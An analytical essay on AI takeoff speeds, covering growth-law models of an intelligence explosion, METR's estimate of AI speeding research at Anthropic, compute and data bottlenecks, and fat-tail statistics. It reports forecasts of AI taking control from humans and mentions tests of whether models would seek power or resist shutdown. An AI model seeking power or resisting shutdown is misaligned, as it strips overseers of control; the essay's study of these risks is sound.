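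Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 LessWrong post that before any AI speeds up research enormously, another should speed it up a little less. Most technologies combine many small innovations, so a team that can do something well in a year can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. He accepts two kinds of exception. A nuclear weapon does not work at all until several breakthroughs come together, and powered flight arrived abruptly partly because very few people were working on it. AI is too valuable to be neglected in that way, so the dispute is about whether general intelligence has something like a critical mass.

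Both sides expect very fast progress once AI matches human researchers, but they disagree mainly about the years before that. In Christiano's version, AI has already changed the world by then, and it may reach human level sooner because weaker systems have been speeding up the research. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this gradual progress to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down. It describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

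Christiano now expects rapid change, though his forecast does not depend on a sudden jump. In lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of AI taking control from humans within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He describes an escalating conflict with AI systems and says recent months have brought roughly the events one might expect shortly before a disaster. So there are warnings, as his 2018 argument implied, but they may come only months ahead. He also said that no quantitative model or reference class supports a particular probability.

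Simple arithmetic shows how gradual automation could produce abrupt results without any critical mass. Suppose AI does a share s of the research work in no time, and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If the speedup equals one divided by the share of work not automated, research goes 2 times as fast at 50% automation, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. By this formula, that rise would speed up research by only about a third, while going from 90% to 99% would speed it up tenfold. But if AI can't speed up a task that makes up a tenth of the work, research can never go more than ten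 times as fast, however good AI becomes at everything else.

### The growth law

GovAI's page summarises a working paper by Alan Chan and 21 colleagues, among them OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, set out the equation at its core, which comes from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

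Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of effective research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is smaller, the gain is less than double because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the research staff is fixed, each doubling of software quality halves its percentage growth rate.

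Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gives the company more or better AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε),

where c = k^λ and ε = λ − β. The returns parameter is r = λ/β, so ε can also be written as β(r − 1), which is positive exactly when r is above 1.

At r = 1 growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. Below 1, doublings take longer and longer. Above 1, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If software quality starts at A₀, it reaches infinity at

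T = 1 / (ε × c × A₀^ε).

Infinite software is impossible, and Chan and colleagues treat T as the point where the model breaks down. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and got a similarly impossible result, an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

Under this law, Yudkowsky was right that moderate growth can continue forever only if r is exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But the equation changes smoothly as r passes 1, so a field slightly above that threshold could look much like one slightly below it for years. If ε were 0.05, for example, software would be doubling only 1.4 times as fast as at the start, even after improving a thousandfold.

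Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. They cite a 90% credible interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09. In the table, β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, as in their example.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time until the model breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.21 times as long as the last | Never |
| 1 | As long as the last | Never |
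| 1.39 | 0.76 times as long as the last | 19 months |
| 2.09 | 0.47 times as long as the last | 8 months |

At the central estimate, the first nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At that speed, a year's worth of today's research would take about five weeks, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame in *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026).

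These estimates come from historical data on how fast AI software improved as companies put more effort into research. The working paper builds on estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who are doubtful about the evidence. Computing power and training data grew along with the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the researchers caused. The estimates are also based on the work of human researchers, while the law applies them to millions of copies of an AI.

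The λ value of 1.40 is particularly suspect because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though large teams usually waste some effort on duplication. If λ and β were both half as large, their ratio, r, would still be 1.39, so an explosion would still happen. But its speed depends on the difference between them, which would also be halved, and the 19 months in the table would become 36.

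### When improvements arrive at random

The growth law treats progress as continuous, but real improvements come one at a time. Li and colleagues therefore modeled separate improvements, each of which multiplies software quality by 1 + h. The waits between improvements are exponentially distributed, and the average rate of improvements is proportional to A^ε, so the average wait gets shorter as software gets better.

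This leaves the threshold at r = 1. Above it the average waits shrink by a constant factor, so their total is finite and an explosion is certain. At or below it the total is infinite. Randomness changes only the date, and how much it does so depends on the size of the improvements:

| Size of each improvement | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost 0 |
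| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

All four rows use ε = 0.39 and the same initial pace. If progress comes from many small improvements, short and long waits between them mostly cancel out. If it depends on a few big ideas, an explosion could come much earlier or much later than the growth law implies.

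As the explosion approaches, uncertainty about its date shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same relative to the expected time left, even for someone who knows every parameter. When each improvement doubles software quality, the wait for the next one is always about 24% of the expected time left, so the date always depends mostly on a few waits. If the expected time left has fallen from 19 months to 1.9, the 90% range still runs from roughly half to 1.7 times the expected time.

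Governments should therefore time their preparations by the current doubling time rather than by a calendar date. In the same case, there is a 5% chance that the time remaining is less than 2.15 times the current doubling time. To have a 95% chance of finishing a safeguard that takes a year to build, a government must start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a government that started building only then would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

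Doubt about r matters far more for long delays. In the smooth version, the time to explosion is T = 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate. The wait exceeds t only if ε is below 1/(gt). If values of ε just above zero are about as likely as one another, with probability density p, then for large t

P(T > t) ≈ p / (g × t),

divided by the probability that ε is positive if we consider only cases in which an explosion happens. Doubling t halves this probability. The waiting time therefore has a fat tail with a tail index of 1, and its mean is infinite even when an explosion is certain to come eventually.

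Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that matches the interval of 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for an explosion is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. Including the cases where an explosion never happens, the chance of none within five years is about 37%, despite the short median wait. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs the crucial events to happen after 2027, and also bad if it fails when they happen that late.

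How soon could someone tell that an explosion had begun? Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement and must choose between steady exponential growth and acceleration. To keep the chance of error at 5% either way, the observer needs approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements. Here z is 1.645, the value that goes with a 5% error, and ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h) is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or about 0.037. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second 8.98, so n is 28.6, or 29 improvements. (An exact calculation gives 30.) Collecting them takes about 11 of the expected 17 months, by which time improvements arrive almost three times as often as at the start.

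With improvements of 1%, the observer can decide after about seven months and has ten left. If each improvement doubles software quality, the observer can decide after 17 months and has less than two left. These are best cases because they assume the observer knows the initial rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who does not know the initial rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10% case, waiting for that many would take roughly 14 of the 17 months. A real observer also sees papers and model releases rather than a complete list of ideas.

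Li and colleagues present all these dates as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts of AI development. The size of an improvement, h, has no direct counterpart in real data, and their basic model leaves out limits on chips and training data.

### Evidence from Anthropic and Google

The best evidence on whether AI has started to speed up its own development comes from METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its investigators studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR estimated that improvement in benchmark scores had sped up by a factor of 1.9, though Mowshowitz quotes it as saying more broadly that it would not be surprised if the true figure for well-specified tasks were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in benchmark scores.

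In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the study, host Luisa Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If we simply divide the extra progress in that proportion, Anthropic without AI would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold them, but it leaves the study's most important number without published support.

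Public evidence suggests that AI helped cause the speed-up, which began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. The Indian Express reported that employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. In a METR research note, Thomas Kwa used a less subjective measure, the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

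The philosopher Toby Ord offers the most serious objection to the 1.9 figure. He argues that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before if the analysis allows for a one-off gain from Mythos's larger training run. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's conclusion rests mainly on the redacted evidence. Both points seem right to me. The published scores alone do not establish a doubling, and 1.4 is within the range that METR said would not surprise it. But METR also said that the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously.

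The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with its rivals. METR thought this might reflect catching up, or rivals tuning their models more closely to the tests. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding but ended up convinced.

Even a true doubling would not show that r is above 1, because AI assistants could provide a one-off increase in research labour whatever the value of r. In the growth law, such an increase speeds up progress at first, but the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. An explosion requires each round of better AI to add enough research labour to more than offset this growing difficulty. Strong evidence of that would be progress that kept accelerating after companies had fully adopted their current tools and while their chips grew at a constant rate. METR says that the speed-up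 may itself be increasing, and that it can't rule out much faster progress within six months.

Anthropic had set a threshold for when AI would speed up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it estimated that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic has since stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

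Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If we treat the other 12% as fully automated work, the earlier formula gives a speed-up of only 1.14, which would be easy to miss. Yet in late November, The News International reported an interview in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

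The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research labour to keep progressing at the same pace, and AI may now be providing that labour. AI would then be a major cause of progress without speeding it up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October report covered, and the head of a competing lab has reasons to sound optimistic. Anthropic and DeepMind do not use the same index or the same definition of AI's contribution, so their reports do not directly contradict each other.

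### Compute, experiments and other bottlenecks

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an AI company cannot copy chips as it copies software. A common way to model this is to write total research input as

K^(2/3) × L^(1/3),

where K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. If K stays fixed, multiplying labour by eight only doubles the input. An automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum says that this correction cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. The same cut would reduce Chan and colleagues' central estimate of r from 1.39 to 0.46, and even the top of their interval would fall to 0.70. On these assumptions there would be no explosion.

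The Anthropic figures fit this picture fairly well. If staff are 12 times as productive and labour has an exponent of one-third, research input rises by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, which is close to METR's estimate of the speed-up. The match is crude, since the productivity figure is self-reported and a benchmark index does not measure software quality directly. But it shows how individual researchers could become far more productive while the company speeds up only modestly. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times during the study. A chip shortage that weakens every gain in labour would not appear as such a bottleneck, because progress would continue.

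Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more experiments as software improves. In the formula, K would grow in proportion to A, just as L does. Total input would be A^(2/3) × A^(1/3), which equals A, and the threefold cut would disappear. The argument about compute probably depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments that require less and less compute, or must test ideas at the scale of the largest models, which keeps growing.

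To help answer that question, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and comparing their results. They also suggest studying how findings carry over from small models to large ones, and running tests that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. An AI company could run such experiments on its own teams. A few would narrow the range for r more than another year of ambiguous trend data.

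Ramez Naam doubts that the labour will be worth as much as the models assume. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times as strong as it is today to sustain itself. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds much less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. This implies a λ in the growth law far below the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. Naam admits that the experimental data are thin and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents, is also a difficult case for his argument, though we cannot infer from one theorem how much another million agents would add.

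Training also takes time, and Exame gives a figure of three months or more for a large model. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents software quality from reaching infinity in a finite time, whatever the value of r. Within each delay period, the research workforce depends only on software from an earlier period, so it can make only finite progress. Ord (2026) similarly concludes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

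A three-month delay would not by itself keep progress slow enough for governments to follow. With that delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times better would be a million times better after another 6.4 months and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that, although real limits would take effect long before then. A company could also shorten the delay by updating existing models instead of training new ones from scratch.

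A shortage of training data would probably slow AI progress in some fields more than others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training problems in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Much other work can't be checked this way. AI might therefore speed up software research, where it is easiest to train, long before it made similar progress in running a factory or treating patients. The feedback loop depends on software research, so a data shortage would do more to limit an intelligence explosion's spread to other fields than to prevent it from starting.

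The supply of chips may also grow over several years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second feedback loop, in which a more productive economy pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of work elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The dispute between the two sides is largely about whether it will, so the simulation shows only how an explosion could overcome a shortage of chips.

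Companies could also deliberately weaken the loop by moving AI researchers from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues find that diverting a constant share only delays an explosion. At λ = 1.40, diverting half would make the explosion take about 2.6 times as long to arrive. In their model, preventing one requires diverting a larger share as capability grows. At Chan and colleagues' central estimates, that share would need to be 47% when software is ten times as good as today's and 85% when it is a thousand times as good. Growth would then be exponential instead of explosive, but safety research might still fall behind the systems it was meant to control.

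## The statistics of rare, extreme events

Doubt about the returns parameter gives the wait for an intelligence explosion a fat tail. Statisticians also find fat tails in records of past events, such as the death tolls of wars, and they have methods for measuring them. The quantity they want is the tail index α in the power law

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α,

where m is the smallest size the law covers. An event ten times as large is 10% as likely at α = 1, but only 0.1% as likely at α = 3.

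| α | Chance of exceeding 10m | Chance of exceeding 100m | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.1% | Finite | Infinite |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Finite | Finite |

When α is 1, events between 10m and 100m are ten times as large as those between m and 10m and a tenth as common. Each tenfold range therefore adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean is infinite. When α is above 1, each range adds less than the one before, and the mean is finite. The variance depends on squared sizes and is finite only when α is above 2.

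Even when the mean is finite, the average of a sample is usually below it. If α is 1.1 and m is 1, the true mean is 11, and about two-thirds of it comes from the largest 1% of events. A sample of 100 events has a 37% chance of containing none of these, in which case the expected sample average is only 3.8. A few samples contain an extremely large event, and their averages are far above the true mean.

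### Estimating the tail index

The Hill estimator is the simplest way to measure α. If sizes above a threshold u follow a power law, the natural logarithm of each size divided by u has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. A statistician takes the k events above the threshold, averages their logarithms and divides one by the result:

α ≈ k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

With k events above the threshold, the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, or 32% for ten events and 5% for 400. A very high threshold leaves few events to average, but lowering it too far brings in ordinary events that follow a different distribution. Statisticians therefore repeat the calculation at many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate stays about the same.

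As an example, α can be estimated from the ten large robust jumps that AI Impacts found. X is the size of a jump in years of earlier progress, and u is AI Impacts' cut-off of 100 years. *Historic trends in structure heights*, by AI Impacts, puts the Pyramid of Djoser about 9,000 years ahead of trend. The other nine jumps range from 132 years for the George Washington Bridge to about 7,000 for nuclear weapons. The ten values of ln(X/u) add up to 20.1, so α is 10/20.1, or about 0.50.

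| Jumps larger than | Number of jumps | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.85 |
| 416 years | 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 to 1.16 |
| 1,335 years | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 to 1.80 |

If α is 0.50, a jump that exceeds 100 years has a 32% chance of exceeding 1,000 years. Across the interval for α, that chance ranges from 14% to 58%. The whole interval in the top row lies below 1, so the mean jump size would be infinite, but this conclusion depends on two events, the pyramid and the bomb. Without them, the estimate of α is 0.70 and the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.27, so the mean could be finite.

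The intervals also assume that the ten jumps are random draws from a single distribution, which they are not. AI Impacts looked for suspected jumps, and spectacular ones come to mind more easily than modest ones, so the estimate of α is probably too low. The list also depends on Grace's judgments of which jumps were robust. It leaves out the Eiffel Tower, which was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead among freestanding structures still standing. Including it at 10,000 years would lower α to 0.45. The George Washington Bridge barely makes the list, and according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*, the sizes of jumps in bridge spans change a lot with the choice of trend line.

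As with explosives, slow earlier progress inflates some of the sizes. The record height for structures took seven thousand years to rise from five metres to thirteen, so almost any large stone pyramid would have been thousands of years ahead of trend. The calculation illustrates the method, but 0.50 is not a usable estimate for a field where performance doubles in months.

### Peaks over a threshold

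Hill's formula works only for power laws. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, offers a more general method called peaks over threshold. Dutch engineers have used the theory to decide how high to build dykes, which have to withstand the highest sea levels.

The method relies on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a large class of distributions, the amount w by which an event exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

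P(X − u > w, given X > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and if ξ is negative, sizes have an upper limit.

To choose the threshold u, an analyst plots the average excess above u for many values of u. The plot rises in a straight line for a power law and stays flat for an exponential. The analyst picks a threshold beyond which the plot looks straight, fits ξ and σ to the events above it, and multiplies the formula by the share of all events that exceed the threshold. This gives the chance that an event exceeds a given size, including sizes larger than any on record.

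Wars and epidemics need one more step, because they cannot kill more people than are alive. Their average death toll must be finite even if the fitted α is below 1. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, deal with this by stretching the data. If Y is the number of deaths, L the lower threshold and H the world's population, they calculate

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)].

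The transformation hardly changes the death tolls of ordinary wars. With H at 7.2 billion and L negligible, the 73 million deaths of the Second World War become 73.4 million. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and that of a war that killed 99% would become 33 billion. Z has no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to it. They then convert the fitted curve back into deaths to calculate what they call the shadow mean, which allows for disasters larger than any in the data.

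### Wars

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the early twentieth century that the frequency of wars falls roughly as a power of their severity. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that a single formula therefore covers both small and catastrophic wars, so a catastrophic war need not be a statistically different kind of event.

Cirillo and Taleb tested the pattern on 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. For the 331 conflicts above their threshold of 25,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, which corresponds to an α of about 0.67. This ξ is four standard errors above 1, the level at which the mean of an unbounded distribution becomes infinite. After scaling past deaths to today's population, they estimated a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths for conflicts above 145,000,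 compared with a plain average of 17.7 million for the same conflicts.

Much of the data is poor. The usual figure of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, could be ten times too high. Cirillo and Taleb therefore drew 100,000 random resamples of their data, and ξ fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5% of them. Choosing different historians' estimates also made almost no difference. These results suggest that an error in a single death toll has little effect on ξ, since even a tenfold error changes one logarithm among hundreds by only 2.3.

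Resampling cannot determine what counts as one war. Historians group more than a century of campaigns as the Mongol invasions. The version of the study in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) splits conflicts that lasted more than 25 years into shorter ones, although Cirillo and Taleb had earlier asked why the cutoff should be 25 years rather than 17. Estimating the shadow mean also requires assuming that the fitted curve holds far beyond the record. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population, so the curve is untested above that point.

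The most public dispute is about whether war has declined. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that it has, partly because no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb reply that conflicts with more than 5 million deaths were on average 93 years apart, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of a decline. If such wars start at random at that rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is 52%. The chance falls to 5% only when the gap reaches about 280 years.

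*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from different data. Clauset used the standard record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counted only battle deaths, whereas Cirillo and Taleb included civilians and the victims of Stalin and Mao. Richardson's power law held for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, but not for smaller ones. Clauset estimated that the postwar peace would have to last nearly another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

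Neither study proves that the risk is unchanged. With so few large wars, even a real decline would be hard to detect, and Clauset notes that historians have good explanations for the peace among European powers. Similarly, ten years without a large jump in AI capability would hardly lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk if such jumps normally came once a century.

### Epidemics and the rival curve

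*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly 40% of the deaths. Twenty-five epidemics passed the threshold of 200,000 deaths, and for these the paper estimated a ξ of 1.62, or an α of about 0.62. The shadow mean above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with an ordinary average of 13.9 million.

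They took this as support for an apparently infinite mean, but the standard error of ξ was 0.52, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.6. That interval includes values below 1, for which the mean would be finite. When they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, ξ stayed above 1, but this tests only for errors in the records, not for the uncertainty from having just 25 large epidemics.

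Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics. Under a log-normal, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Its tail is heavy but not fat, because it eventually falls faster than any power law, and its mean is always finite. Corral found that the log-normal fitted significantly better than a power law unless he looked only at the 21 largest epidemics, where the two were indistinguishable. The fitted α also kept rising as he raised the threshold, as it would if the data came from a log-normal. (The estimates for the ten technological jumps rise in the same way, though with so few jumps this could easily be chance.)

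The two sides' published fits nevertheless give very similar odds for most of the range that matters:

| Chance that an epidemic on the list kills more than | Cirillo and Taleb's fit | Corral's log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 22% | 21% |
| 10 million | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 100 million | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 0.25% |

So we cannot tell from the data which curve is right, and the choice barely matters for epidemics up to the size of the Black Death. Corral's log-normal has a finite mean of about 25 million deaths, but this is limited reassurance because more than half of that mean comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb's advice to plan for extremes rather than averages holds under either curve. Taleb has made related arguments in a dispute with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock.

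### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that doubt about a distribution can create a fat tail even when the distribution itself has a thin one. He was writing about climate change. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption, Y, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, in proportion to consumption raised to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is then

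E[e^(−ηY)] = e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2).

This is finite for any known σ. But people have to estimate σ from a limited number of observations, and under standard assumptions the probability of a very large σ falls only as a power law. The exponential grows faster than that probability shrinks, so the average over all possible values of σ is infinite.

With η = 2 and μ = 0, the expected value is 7.4 if σ is 1 and about 79 trillion if σ is 4. A one-in-a-billion chance that σ is 4 would therefore add about 79,000 to the expected value, and still larger values of σ would add more. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has now to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He suggested capping the loss with something like the monetary value people put on their own lives, extended to civilisation, and did not recommend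 unlimited spending. How much society should give up then depends heavily on the cap.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Expected loss is infinite only if the tail is fat and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People accept small risks of death in exchange for money or convenience, which they would not do if they considered death infinitely bad. The theorem's reasoning would also require unlimited spending against asteroids and every other conceivable catastrophe, so it could not help a government choose among them. Nordhaus added that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens.

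Nordhaus's objections rule out an infinite expected loss, but if most of the expected loss comes from outcomes far outside the data, two reasonable analysts can still choose different caps and get very different answers. The argument that governments can learn and adjust is also weaker for a sudden jump in AI than for climate change, which gives them decades to observe and respond.

### Extreme value theory applied to AI

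In Perrier's toy model, harm begins when a parameter a, such as computing power, passes a critical level c. In the main example, the system's state then moves away from safety in proportion to the square root of a − c. If harm grows with the square of that distance, it is proportional to a − c. Harm then has a power-law tail only if a has one. An exponential distribution of a would give harm an exponential tail.

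Perrier's theorem does not fit this example. It assumes that the margin by which a must exceed c shrinks to zero as harm grows, but in the example the margin increases. The margin would shrink if harm were infinite at the threshold and fell beyond it. Harm would then have a power-law tail for almost any smooth distribution of a. But the most dangerous systems would be those that had only just crossed the threshold, and it is hard to see why that would be true of computing power. The model also has no data behind it, so it gives no estimate of any tail index.

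*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses plenty of data and aims to predict behaviour too rare to appear in pre-release tests, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions, so such behaviour can still appear after release.

A single answer reveals only whether the model misbehaved that time. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability p that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even when every answer seen so far has been harmless. They converted each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the share of queries above each score on the other axis. In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that the worst query among n has a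 probability Q(n) given by

−ln Q(n) = K × n^(−c),

where K and c are constants taken from the fit. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The left-hand side has then fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.9, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 2%. This is extreme value theory without a fat tail, since the scores have an exponential one and a probability cannot exceed 100%.

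Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, which let them check their forecasts. They made each forecast using between 100 and 1,000 queries, then compared it with the results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For misuse, that figure was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the results of 90,000 later ones. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though the answers may not predict what a model does in practice.

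For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test scores, including the ordinary ones, and used it to predict how often queries would pass a dangerous level that none had reached in testing. Its predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, while the method that used only the top ten scores was wrong by a factor of six or seven. A curve that describes ordinary cases well can fail badly in the tail. The researchers could detect this failure only because they had thousands of further queries to check.

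The top ten scores vary by chance from one test set to the next. The experiments never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as the test set contained, and they drew the later queries from the same source as the test queries, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. A new model also has different probabilities for every query, so developers have to repeat the measurements after each release.

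A civilisation-wide capability jump would change the process that a forecaster had fitted. Jones and colleagues could sample one fixed model as often as they liked, but AI has only one history, so there are no others on which to test a forecast. Waiting for more data would not help much. At AI Impacts' rate of one large robust jump per thousand years of a trend's history, collecting a hundred jumps would take about 100,000 trend-years. Even then, the typical error in α would be 10%, and most of those jumps would have little in common with AI.

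Developers could collect better data on smaller surprises. Before each release, a company could forecast the new model's score on several hundred tasks, then record how far the results exceeded the forecasts. Analysts could then fit a peaks-over-threshold model to the largest gaps. However, a single improvement in training can raise many scores at once, so several hundred results from one model might amount to only a few independent observations.

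## How forecasters put probabilities on a breakthrough

AI has had too few large jumps for anyone to estimate the tail of their distribution, but forecasters still publish odds on a breakthrough. Most of these odds are about when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing any mental task as well as a person. Reaching that level early doesn't require a jump, since fast but steady progress might get there just as soon.

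### Counting years of failure

The simplest method uses no knowledge of how AI works. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is therefore

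1 / (n + 2).

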